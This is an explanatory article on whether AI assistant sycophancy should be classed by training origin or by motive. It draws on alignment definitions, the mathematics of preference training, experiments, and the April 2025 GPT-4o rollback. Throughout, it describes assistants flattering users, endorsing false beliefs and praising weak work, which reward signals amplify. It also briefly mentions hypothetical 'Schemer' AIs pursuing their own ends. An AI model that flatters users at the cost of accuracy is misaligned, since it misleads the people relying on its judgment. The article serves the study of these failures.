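# Classifying AI assistant failures by training origin or by motive

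## What does it mean to sort a failure by its origin or by its motive?

An AI assistant is a language model that a developer has trained to answer questions and carry out requests. Some of its failures are slips, such as a wrong sum. Others come from a disposition, which is a stable tendency to respond in a certain way to a certain kind of situation. The assistant acquired this tendency in training and acts on it fluently. One much-studied disposition is sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the cost of accuracy. Its most visible form is flattery. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people intend, have several labels for a failure like this. It might show that the assistant was not trying to do what people wanted, that its developer rewarded the wrong thing, or that it lacked the skill to do better.

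One example will serve throughout. A user who wants to know whether an argument holds up pastes it in, adds "I really like this argument" and asks for comments. The argument is weak, but the assistant praises it.

The example follows an experiment by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They asked five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta to comment on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems. They presented the same text both without any hint of the user's opinion and with a line such as "I really like the argument" or "I really dislike the argument". GPT-4 then judged whether the comments were more positive than those given without a hint. The comments were usually more positive when the user claimed to like the text or to have written it, and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it.

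Praising an argument is a failure only if the argument is weak. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) likewise counts agreement as sycophantic only where the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance. The paper found that, across 14 models, such agreement became more common when a profile matching the user came directly before the question. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, though discouraging or moralizing "wet blanket" replies had become slightly more common.

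### Two answers to "why did it do that?"

Someone who asks why the assistant praised the weak argument could be asking about the assistant's training. One answer might be that the people who rated its replies tended to prefer agreeable ones. That preference would be a training origin, which is the feature of the data, the reward or the learning process that produced the disposition.

The question could also be about the moment of the reply, and the answer might then be that the assistant was trying to please the user. This is an in-the-moment motive, meaning what the model is aiming at when it produces a particular output. But the model may have no aim at all. Perhaps the words "I really like" simply make warm words more probable, as "Dear Sir" at the top of a letter makes "Yours faithfully" more probable at the bottom.

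Knowing a failure's origin is not enough to identify its motive. Suppose the raters did prefer agreement. A model trained on their ratings could aim to win the user's approval. It could also be sincerely trying to help, but wrongly believe that people who say they like an argument want encouragement. It could have lost some of its ability to see flaws in text that someone has endorsed, or it could have just picked up a verbal habit. Any of these models might write the same paragraph of praise.

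We can't infer a failure's origin from its motive either. An aim of pleasing people could come from human ratings, from an automated judge instructed to reward supportiveness, or from examples of flattering replies that the model learned to imitate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the source of sycophancy as unresolved, with earlier studies tracing it to different parts of training and deployment. Finding the source would still leave the question of motive open.

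A failure's origin shows developers what to change before the next training run, while its motive, if it has one, helps them predict what the current model will do in untested situations. For example, if developers penalize open praise, an assistant that seeks approval might instead leave an argument's worst flaw out of its comments, but a habit of praise triggered by a few cue words would not lead to this workaround.

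### How developers make an assistant

A claim about training origin has to point somewhere in the training process, and that process has several stages.

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing, much of it from the web. The resulting base model contains a lot of knowledge but does not reliably answer questions. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, calls this "knowledge without behavior". Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplies George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida, gambling law and the Gregorian calendar, as a scraped web page might.

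The next stage is imitation, in which developers train the model to predict good replies to example prompts. This teaches it the question-and-answer format. The early standard recipe, which OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022, used around 10,000 such examples, most written by people. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, used about a million, most generated by other models. A model can learn to flatter at this stage if the example replies contain flattery.

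In preference training, the next stage, people compare two replies to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to score replies. The assistant then generates replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Lambert explains that, unlike in imitation, the training signal applies to the whole reply rather than to each successive word, and it indicates which replies are better without specifying what to write. The score is a proxy for what users and developers care about, and if raters favor agreeable replies, the reward model will learn to give them higher scores. Lambert lists sycophancy, verbosity and rigidity among the results of overdoing this stage.

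For mathematics and programming, developers can often do without a reward model. An automatic checker compares the final answer with a known one or runs the code, and reinforcement learning uses the result as the reward. No such checker exists for tasks like commenting on an argument, so developers rely on human judgement or, increasingly, on that of another language model. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model compares two replies against a written principle, and its choices replace human ones. In rubric-based training, a judge scores each reply against a list of criteria for that prompt. One rubric that Lambert reproduces, for a request about museum artifacts, includes a criterion anyone could check (exactly five artifacts) and others that are closer to taste (engaging language that stimulates curiosity). His rule of thumb is that human preference data are noisy but have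 little bias, while AI-generated preferences have little noise but more bias. A judge model that favours agreeable replies would therefore favour them consistently.

*What Broke & Why* calls reinforcement learning "a sculptor, not a source" because it reshapes attempts that a model already makes and cannot reinforce one that the model never makes. If that is right, a full account of where flattery came from has to explain both how the model came to produce flattering replies at all and what made them more frequent. Different kinds of sycophancy may also need separate explanations. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 checkpoints, or saved versions of models, from five model families and found two sycophantic behaviours with different origins. Abandoning a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent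 from base models and present in every checkpoint that had gone through later training. They measured changes of answer, though, and praise for a weak argument may have a different origin.

Current training recipes are messier than this sequence. DeepSeek, which documented its process unusually well, alternated between imitation and reinforcement learning to train its reasoning model R1. The last stage combined automatic checks with reward models for general preferences. Some developers now train several specialist models and merge their skills into one; Lambert reports nine specialists for Kimi K3. The makers of leading commercial models disclose less. Anthropic says it pretrained Claude Sonnet 5.5 on a mix of public, private and synthetic data, then did "substantial post-training" towards the values in its constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. Outsiders therefore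 have little evidence of which training stage led such a model to flatter.

### Intent alignment: what the assistant is trying to do

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed training from human feedback, made the best-known attempt to define alignment by motive. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), he wrote that an AI system A is aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he called this property by the more specific name "intent alignment."

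Christiano models alignment on a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what H wants. Such a person can misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect or not know that H would mind it, and still be aligned. He calls alignment a "statement about the motives of the assistant, not about their knowledge or ability". More knowledge would make the assistant better at the job without making it more aligned. He adds that the concept may not apply to very weak systems, because it may be meaningless to ask whether an assistant is aligned with H if it cannot recognize H.

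Christiano then settles an ambiguity in "what H wants". Suppose A believes that H likes apples and goes to buy some, but H prefers oranges. On a *de re* reading, which looks at the particular thing A is trying to do, A is not trying to do what H wants, because H doesn't want A to buy apples. On a *de dicto* reading, A is trying to do "whatever H wants", under that description, and is buying apples because it is mistaken about what H likes. Christiano intends the *de dicto* reading and counts A as aligned. He concedes that the other reading would be defensible, but prefers his own because it leaves out problems that he considers less urgent and likely to need different techniques.

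Flattery can come from the same kind of mistake as in the apples example. Suppose an assistant is trying to do what the user wants and takes "I really like this argument" as a sign that the user wants encouragement, when the user actually wants to know whether the argument holds up. On Christiano's definition, this assistant is aligned but mistaken. An assistant that understood what the user wanted and praised the argument to win approval would be misaligned, though the two transcripts could be identical.

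A mistaken belief about what H wants doesn't excuse every failure, because Christiano applies the same standard to finding out what H wants. An aligned A would decide whether to ask about apples and oranges by weighing how much the choice matters to H, how confident it is in its guess and how annoying the question would be. If the user is about to submit the argument to a journal, an assistant that is trying to help and is unsure what the user wants has good reason to ask "Do you want encouragement or criticism?" An assistant that never asks, however high the stakes, looks less like the shopper who was mistaken about which fruit H wanted, though Christiano allows that failing to ask could also be a mistake.

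It is also unclear who H is, because the definition has a single operator, whereas an assistant serves both a user and a developer. In the example, the user wants an honest opinion, so the two agree. If the user wanted only approval and the developer wanted accuracy, the same praise would satisfy only the user.

Christiano calls his definition "extremely imprecise", partly because it is unclear how to apply words such as "intention" and "motive" to an AI system. He thinks it is a mistake to equate a system's motive with the objective its training optimized. He compares this to evolution, which optimized humans for reproductive fitness without giving each human an incentive to maximize it. By the same reasoning, the fact that training rewarded approval does not show that the assistant was seeking approval when it praised the argument.

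The definition also leaves it unclear whether a verbal habit with no motive behind it counts as misalignment. In the AXRP interview, Christiano described a system as misaligned if it is not trying to do what people want. Read literally, that includes an assistant that is not trying to do anything. But his stereotypical bad case was a system working at cross purposes to humanity, and reflexive politeness hardly fits that description.

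### Outer alignment, inner alignment and capability robustness

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger proposed a scheme that takes training into account. *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology* (Hubinger, 2020) keeps the term intent alignment and places under it the conditions that would bring it about. Its definitions rely on the behavioural objective, which is the goal that a system's behaviour appears to serve. The "optimal policy" for a goal is how the system would act if it pursued that goal without mistakes. The base objective is the one used in training, such as a reward model's score.

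| Term | What it describes | When it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Impact alignment | An agent | It takes no actions that people would judge bad, dangerous or catastrophic |
| Intent alignment | An agent | Flawless pursuit of its behavioural objective would be impact aligned with humans |
| Outer alignment | A training objective | Every model that performed optimally on it, given perfect training and unlimited data, would be intent aligned |
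| Objective robustness | An agent | Flawless pursuit of its behavioural objective would be aligned with the base objective |
| Inner alignment | A model that itself runs a search for ways to meet an internal goal | Flawless pursuit of that internal goal would be aligned with the base objective |
| Capability robustness | An agent | It performs well on its behavioural objective even in situations unlike its training |

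Hubinger connects the terms by implication:

- inner alignment → objective robustness
- outer alignment and objective robustness → intent alignment
- intent alignment and capability robustness → impact alignment

The flattering assistant can fail at different points in this chain. Suppose the reward model gives its highest scores to praise whenever a user professes to like something. A model that performed perfectly on that score would flatter, so the objective is not outer aligned. Suppose instead that the reward was sound, but the training prompts hardly ever paired a weak argument with an author who was fond of it. "Agree with the user" would then have scored well, and the model could have learned it as its goal. This is a failure of objective robustness, and it is a failure of inner alignment only if the model runs an internal search of the kind Hubinger describes. Finally, suppose the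 model's behaviour is consistent with the goal of honest feedback wherever it understands the material, but this argument belongs to a field where it cannot spot the flaw. That is a failure of capability robustness, and the model is still intent aligned.

Hubinger states explicitly that solving the subproblems should solve the problem above them, but that the problem above may also be solved without solving them. So a bad training objective does not prove that a particular model has bad intent. Outer alignment is about models that score perfectly on the objective, and no real training run produces such a model. A model could be trained for a while with a reward that favours flattery and still try to give honest feedback.

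Hubinger and Christiano both use the phrase "intent alignment", but they test for it in slightly different ways. Christiano's definition is about what the system is trying to do. Hubinger's is about the goal that best fits the system's behaviour, which can't be identified from one reply. If the assistant stops praising as soon as the user asks for blunt criticism, the goal "give users what they seem to want" fits its behaviour better than "please users at all costs".

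A critical review posted with Hubinger's definitions questions whether the behavioural objective is well defined, since Hubinger's formal version depends on a "perfect" method for inferring goals from behaviour that nobody has specified. The *Alignment Newsletter*, in a comment on the same page, doubts that failures of objective can be cleanly separated from failures of capability, because it expects performance to improve smoothly with more data and larger models. The second objection seems more troublesome for flattery, because an assistant that is slightly worse at finding flaws in arguments the user is fond of could plausibly be showing either kind of failure.

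Alex Turner objects to the strategy behind the split between outer and inner alignment, which is to write down what people want as a training objective and then get the AI to care only about that objective. According to CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem* (2023), a notice from the research centre where he worked, Turner holds that every step of this plan adds a serious and unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption. If he is right, a reward can do its job without accurately stating what the developer wants, and showing that it was inaccurate explains less about a failure than it seems to.

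### Three verdicts, two kinds of claim

The praise for the weak argument can now be classified in three ways. Intent misalignment means the assistant was not trying to do what its user or developer wanted when it wrote the praise. Outer misspecification means training rewarded something other than what the developer wanted. Incompetence means the assistant had no contrary aim but fell short because it lacked skill or information.

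Outer misspecification is a cause in training and intent misalignment is a state of the model, so both can be true of the same reply, though people often treat them as rivals. Similarly, a patient can have lung cancer caused by smoking. If raters rewarded agreement and the model came to aim at approval as a result, the developer misspecified the reward and the assistant is misaligned in intent. Finding the faulty reward explains how that aim arose, but the model still has it.

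Outer misspecification can also accompany incompetence. Raters who reward fluent comments over correct ones may produce an assistant that never learned to check an argument. In the apples version of flattery, a faulty reward taught the assistant something false about what users want, and it flattered them because it was trying to give them what they wanted. Intent misalignment can also occur without outer misspecification. For example, a model trained on a sound reward may learn to agree with users because agreement happened to fit the training examples.

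Intent misalignment and incompetence are the two labels that conflict, because intent misalignment requires an aim contrary to what people wanted and incompetence rules one out. Choosing between them requires knowing whether the model, when it replied, could recognize that the argument was weak, whether it could tell that the user wanted to be told so, and what it was aiming at, if anything. Not everyone thinks all three are needed. Under one proposed rule, the capability test, a model is misaligned if it could have given the reply the user wanted and could tell that the user wanted it. Other definitions, including Google DeepMind's, separate the two differently.

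## How does training on human preferences produce flattery?

Preference training uses raters' many choices between replies to change how often an assistant gives each kind of reply. If raters slightly favour flattery, the assistant can end up favouring it much more strongly, by an amount that can be calculated with the standard mathematics.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) sets out the mathematics of training on human preferences, which starts from a rater's choice between two replies. If someone shares a weak argument that they wrote and like, one reply might praise it and the other might point out the flaw. The record shows which reply the rater chose, but not why or how strongly they preferred it.

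### From choices to scores

Developers usually turn these choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It assumes that every reply has a hidden score r, and that raters pick the higher-scoring reply more often, though not always:

P(rater prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The probability that raters prefer one reply to another depends only on the gap between the two replies' scores. With no gap, raters split evenly. With a gap of 1, they pick the higher-scoring reply 73% of the time, and with a gap of 2, 88% of the time. Conversely, if raters prefer reply A to reply B with probability p, A scores ln(p/(1 − p)) more than B. So if they prefer the flattering reply 62% of the time, it scores ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.49, more than the candid one.

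The reward model is often a copy of the assistant with an extra layer that outputs a single number, the score r. For each comparison, its training loss is −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). The loss is high when the reward model scores the rejected reply well above the chosen one. If raters split 62 to 38 between two replies, the average loss is lowest when the more popular reply scores 0.49 higher, because a wider gap would raise the loss on the 38 more than it would lower the loss on the 62. A reward model that fits the data well therefore reproduces the raters' preference, whatever their reasons for it.

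### Optimization with a penalty for drift

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant to maximize this quantity:

average reward − β × drift from the starting model

Drift here means the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of ln(new probability/old probability) over the replies that the adjusted model gives. The number β sets how heavily drift is penalized. Developers include the penalty because the reward model is accurate only for replies similar to those it was trained on, and because without it the assistant could end up giving only a few high-scoring answers.

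The best possible trade-off has an exact form:

new probability = old probability × exp(reward/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the new probabilities for a prompt add up to 1, so the new probability is proportional to the old one times exp(reward/β). Because the formula multiplies the old probability, a reply that the starting model never gives will still never appear. A low β weakens the penalty for drifting from the starting model and magnifies differences in reward.

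Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, skips the separate reward model. The assistant's own probabilities imply a reward for each reply, and DPO fits those probabilities directly to the raters' choices. The ideal result is the same as with a separate reward model, so an assistant trained with DPO also learns any lean towards flattery in those choices.

### A worked example

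Suppose β is 0.25 and, when people say they like their own weak arguments, the starting model flatters them in 30% of its replies and is candid in the rest. If raters prefer the flattering reply 62% of the time, its reward is 0.49 higher than the candid reply's.

1. The reward gap multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(0.49/0.25), or about 7.1.
2. The odds start at 30 to 70, or 0.43. They rise to 0.43 × 7.1, or about 3.0.
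3. Odds of 3.0 to 1 mean that about 75% of replies now flatter.

The optimum is 75% because any more flattery would increase the penalty for drift by more than it increased the reward. Moving from 30% to 75% raises the average reward by 0.22 and incurs a penalty of 0.11. Moving from 30% to 95% would raise the reward by 0.32, but the penalty would be 0.24.

The table shows the final share of flattering replies for other values of β and other degrees of preference, always starting from 30%.

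| Raters prefer the flattering reply | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62% of the time | 41% | 53% | 75% | 98% |
| 56% of the time | 35% | 41% | 53% | 83% |
| 45% of the time | 26% | 22% | 16% | 5% |

The last row shows that the same process suppresses flattery if raters lean slightly against it.

The example simplifies a lot. It sorts replies into two kinds and gives every reply of a kind the same score, though length, tone and accuracy would also affect a real score. It assumes that the Bradley-Terry model describes raters correctly, that the reward model has learned their lean exactly and that optimization reaches the ideal trade-off. Real training has limited data and only approximates the optimum. The example also treats one prompt on its own, but changing a real model's replies to one prompt changes its replies to others.

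The calculation's inputs are the old probabilities, the raters' choices and β, and none of these represents an aim of pleasing anyone. If raters preferred replies with bullet points 62% of the time, the same arithmetic would raise the share of replies with bullet points from 30% to 75%, and few people would conclude that the model was trying to win the favor of people who like bullet points.

### Do raters prefer agreement?

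The 62% figure is invented, but researchers have measured this bias in real data. Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of replies from the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf, a public Anthropic dataset of human comparisons. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more empathetic. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature swayed raters when the others were equal. The model correctly predicted 71.3% of choices left out of its training data, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same dataset.

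Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which reply raters preferred, though not always the strongest. The effects were modest, as no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, which would put raters near the 56% row of the table. Raters also favoured truthful replies, so they rewarded both honesty and agreement.

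When the user is wrong, a reply cannot both agree with them and be accurate. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions. For each one, they compared a persuasive sycophantic reply with a bare correction and with a correction that explained the error. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply above the bare correction 95% of the time. This may partly reflect a preference for fuller answers, since the bare correction gave no details. The explained correction usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

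Five human raters judged each pair. They also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They could not look anything up, and they were not the users who held the misconceptions. Some of them probably chose the sycophantic reply because it convinced them, not because they wanted to be flattered or to see anyone else flattered.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues later measured this lean toward agreement in three datasets, using a language model to judge how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The two replies were equally agreeable in most comparisons in two of the datasets, and such ties were the most common result in the third. When the replies differed in agreeableness, people preferred the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in hh-rlhf and in Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from users of a public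 website. In Community Alignment, which draws on annotators in five countries, the figure was about 52%.

Much of this preference was reasonable, because raters often favoured agreement with true claims. The datasets differed when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters. In Chatbot Arena, the more agreeable reply won more often than it lost, by 23.4 percentage points. The margin was 3.4 points in hh-rlhf, and in Community Alignment the more agreeable reply lost slightly more often than it won. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that when a dataset is full of valid claims, raters could favour agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to agree in general.

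Raters may also respond more to warmth than to agreement. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a study of how models protect users' self-image, compared preferred and rejected replies to 1,404 requests for personal advice. The preferred replies contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

Replacing human raters with an AI judge does not necessarily remove the pressure toward flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading rubrics for desirable values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained separate copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on rubrics emphasizing each of 20 values or its opposite. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9%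 when the rubric emphasized the value and 36.9% when it emphasized the opposite, and it was higher with the value than with its opposite in all 20 cases. However, the researchers had picked those values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, and 20 random values had effects in both directions.

### When optimization amplifies agreement

The worked example gave every flattering reply the same score. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) dropped that assumption in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback) and worked out when optimization makes agreement with false beliefs more common. They count a reply as sycophantic only if it endorses a false belief the user has signalled, which excludes mistakes the model would have made anyway.

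Their condition compares two averages. Take the agreeing replies that the starting model might give to a prompt, and average exp(reward/β) over them, counting likelier replies more. Call this M₁, and call the same average for correcting replies M₀. If the starting model agrees with probability p, then:

change in the probability of agreeing = p(1 − p)(M₁ − M₀) / Z

Agreement increases exactly when M₁ is larger than M₀. In the worked example, setting the candid reply's reward at zero makes M₀ equal to 1, M₁ about 7.09 and Z about 2.83. Agreement therefore rises by 0.3 × 0.7 × 6.09/2.83, or about 0.45, from 30% to 75%. If a model almost never endorses the false belief, p(1 − p) is close to zero, so there is little sycophancy to amplify.

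When optimization is weak, meaning that β is high, the condition becomes simpler: agreement increases if agreeing replies have the higher average reward. Strong optimization gives more weight to the highest-scoring replies, which can reverse the result. Suppose every agreeing reply scores 1, while one correcting reply in ten scores 5 and the rest score 0. Agreeing replies have the higher average, 1 against 0.5, so weak optimization increases agreement. Strong optimization instead favours the rare corrections that score 5. Similarly, a few extremely high-scoring flattering replies could cause strong optimization to increase agreement even if agreeing replies have the lower average.

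Shapira and colleagues trace the difference in average reward between agreeing and correcting replies to the raters. They take only pairs with one reply of each kind and average the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing one. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices, agreeing replies earn more reward on average exactly when the average log-odds is positive.

Training on human preferences can make agreement less common even when raters prefer it in most comparisons. If 90% of agreeing replies beat corrections 60% of the time and the other 10% win only 1% of the time, raters would choose agreement in 54% of comparisons. But the average log-odds would be about −0.09, so weak optimization would make agreement less common.

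The paper suggests that raters might favour agreement with a false belief because a supportive reply feels better to read, or because they share the misconception. The second explanation led the team to conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, but they did not test this.

#### Testing the prediction

To find out how often reward models favour agreement, the team used factual questions that included a wrong guess from the user. In one, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and suggests that it can. For each prompt, the team instructed a model to write 64 replies supporting the user and 64 correcting the user. Public reward models trained on human comparisons then scored all the replies.

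The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, while the reward favoured correction on the majority. These shares were similar for three reward models with between 0.4 and 7 billion parameters. Shapira and colleagues note that the instructions may have changed the tone of the replies as well as their stance, so an encouraging style might explain some of the preference for agreement.

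The next experiment tested whether the reward gap predicts behaviour. A different model answered each prompt several times, and the researchers kept the answer that the reward model scored highest. As the number of attempts grew, sycophancy increased on prompts where agreement had earned the higher reward and decreased on those where correction had. This difference is good evidence that the reward caused the change. A version of the model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version before it, but this compares only one pair of models.

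Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that optimizing replies with a reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. When they used Claude 2's reward model to choose the best of up to 32 replies, the chosen replies were less likely to change an answer to suit the user's beliefs or repeat the user's mistakes. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, repeating mistakes became more common, as did giving warmer feedback on arguments that users liked. A reward model scores many qualities at once, so its effect on flattery can depend on the prompts and the optimization method.

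#### A proposed correction

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply endorses a user's false belief. They prove that one size of penalty prevents agreement from increasing while otherwise changing the result of training as little as possible. In the notation used here, that penalty is β × ln(M₁/M₀), or zero if that is negative. In the worked example the penalty is 0.49, which exactly cancels the flattering reply's advantage.

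This would only return flattery to its original 30%. The penalty also requires detecting agreement reliably during training. People often imply their beliefs without stating them, and training may lead the model to produce replies that the detector misjudges. The team did not train a model with the correction, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy by subtracting an agreement score when selecting among several replies.

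### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of flattery in a commercial assistant came from an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes how the assistant began to praise virtually any idea and, according to users, even supported delusions.

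OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, says the team focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The company's more technical *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, explains that OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data.

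Each change had looked beneficial individually. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Suppose, in an invented example, that the main signal scores a flattering reply 0.3 below a candid one, and the thumbs signal scores it 0.5 above. If the thumbs signal has 10% of the weight, the flattering reply scores 0.22 lower overall. At 50%, it scores 0.10 higher, and optimization starts to increase flattery.

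Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. That trial relied partly on thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences, so it was poorly suited to catching a problem that came from rewarding what users liked. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they did not identify sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the positive results from users, a decision it later called wrong.

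By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the metrics looked good.

The episode shows that an update can pass a developer's usual checks and still make a model much more flattering. It is weaker evidence about which part of the update was responsible. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said that the changes "may have played a part" and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It published no experiment in which it removed only the thumbs signal.

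### Sycophancy from other sources

A model may already flatter often before preference training starts. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in Claude 2 before its reinforcement learning began. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) investigated this in three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had released saved versions from each stage of training.

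Three tests measured whether each version abandoned correct answers under pressure, agreed with users' opinions, and protected users' self-image when giving advice. After imitation training alone, the models' scores were already at least 92% as high as after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. On the advice test, the closest of the three to flattery, Tülu 3's score rose from 47.5% to 74.5% during imitation training and was 73.7% after preference training.

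These results suggest that human ratings are not the main source of sycophancy in every model. But human ratings may have influenced the imitation stage too, because many of the example replies were written by other language models that had gone through preference training. The three models are also small, and larger ones may behave differently.

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in one of the same models. OLMo 3 abandoned 12% of its correct answers under pressure before DPO and 32% afterwards. In Yang and colleagues' pressure test, the increase at that stage was only 3.3 points, from a much higher starting level. Blank and colleagues challenged short answers to multiple-choice questions once, while Yang and colleagues used mathematical and medical questions with increasingly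 forceful rebuttals. Estimates of how much preference training contributes therefore depend a good deal on the test.

A human preference for agreement does not explain the increase that Blank and colleagues found. For about half of OLMo 3's preference data, its developers simply labeled replies from a large model, Qwen3-32B, as preferred and replies from a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, as rejected. The large model gave better answers, but it also abandoned correct answers 22.5 times as often under pressure. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that the tiny model's replies were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%.

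The preferred replies agreed with users about as often as the rejected ones, and Blank and colleagues found no example of a model giving in to a user's false correction. Removing the 60,000 examples that seemed most responsible for the assistant's sycophancy did not reduce it. The assistant apparently learned sycophancy from many slight differences between the two models' writing, so preference training can increase sycophancy even when nobody has chosen a sycophantic reply.

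### Why the cause leaves the motive open

There is fairly strong evidence that rewarding agreement can increase it. Shapira and colleagues predicted the direction of change from the rewards, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues produced a difference by changing only the judge's rubric. Both teams measured scores and replies, but neither tested what a model was aiming at. The formula for the optimum doesn't show that either, because it gives only the share of replies that would be flattering, and any internal process that produces that share satisfies it.

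A model that sought approval, one that mistakenly thought users wanted encouragement, and one that flattered only out of verbal habit could all reach 75% flattery. If they gave the same replies to the training prompts, they would earn the same reward, so the reward would not favour any of them. Telling them apart would require evidence from inside the model or from situations where their replies differ.

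In its first account, OpenAI called the April version of GPT-4o's replies "disingenuous", and in its second it wrote that the model "aimed to please the user". Both descriptions fit what users saw, but OpenAI reported no test of whether the model was pursuing approval or recognized that the ideas it praised were bad.

The OLMo 3 result is harder to explain as learning to win approval, because the preference data did not systematically reward agreement. An approval-seeking motive is still possible, since the large model may have given in to users because it was seeking their approval, and its replies might have passed on that aim. If it gave in out of habit, its replies might have passed on only the habit.

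## Was the training target wrong, or did the model learn the wrong lesson?

A developer whose assistant flatters users could blame the ratings or what the model learned from them. Both explanations came up in an exchange under the 2021 essay *Why AI Alignment Could Be Hard with Modern Deep Learning*. In the essay, the researcher Ajeya Cotra compared AI training to an eight-year-old hiring an adult to run an inherited company. The child can judge candidates only by how they behave in a trial, and any of three types might do well in it: Saints, who want to help; Sycophants, who do whatever makes the child happy in the short term; and Schemers, who want the company's wealth for their own purposes.

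A reader asked which kind of failure would produce a Sycophant. The reader thought a crude reward based on human ratings could do it, because a model that did well on such a reward would pursue the raters' approval. The reader thought a sensible, well-specified reward could also do it, if training happened to find approval-seeking more easily than the intended goal. Cotra replied that she had imagined an outer alignment failure, assuming "naive RL from human feedback", but she did not rule out the second route.

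The essay gives an example of how a model might learn the wrong lesson from a correct training target. A network sees many red objects of one shape, all correctly labelled "thneebs". It then has to choose which is a thneeb: a red object of another shape, or an object of the same shape in another colour. The labels fit a rule based on shape and a rule based on colour equally well, but people tend to go by shape, while neural networks usually go by colour.

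### Goal misgeneralization

Researchers call this kind of failure goal misgeneralization when what the model learns is a goal. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, say that it occurs when a model in a new situation meets these conditions:

- It has the capabilities needed to achieve the intended goal.
- Its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal.
- Its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

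"Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals" provisionally defines a model as capable of a task if developers could quickly tune it to do the task well, for instance with a better prompt or a little extra training. It defines the model's behaviour as consistent with the goal of doing a task if an observer could view the behaviour as doing that task well. The model need not represent the goal internally or want anything, so a finding of goal misgeneralization doesn't establish what motive, if any, the model had at the time.

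The capability condition excludes models that fail because they lack the ability to do the task. An earlier definition by Di Langosco and colleagues required only that the model act in a goal-directed way and earn little reward. Under the stricter definition, an assistant that praises a weak argument qualifies only if it could have found the flaw with modest help.

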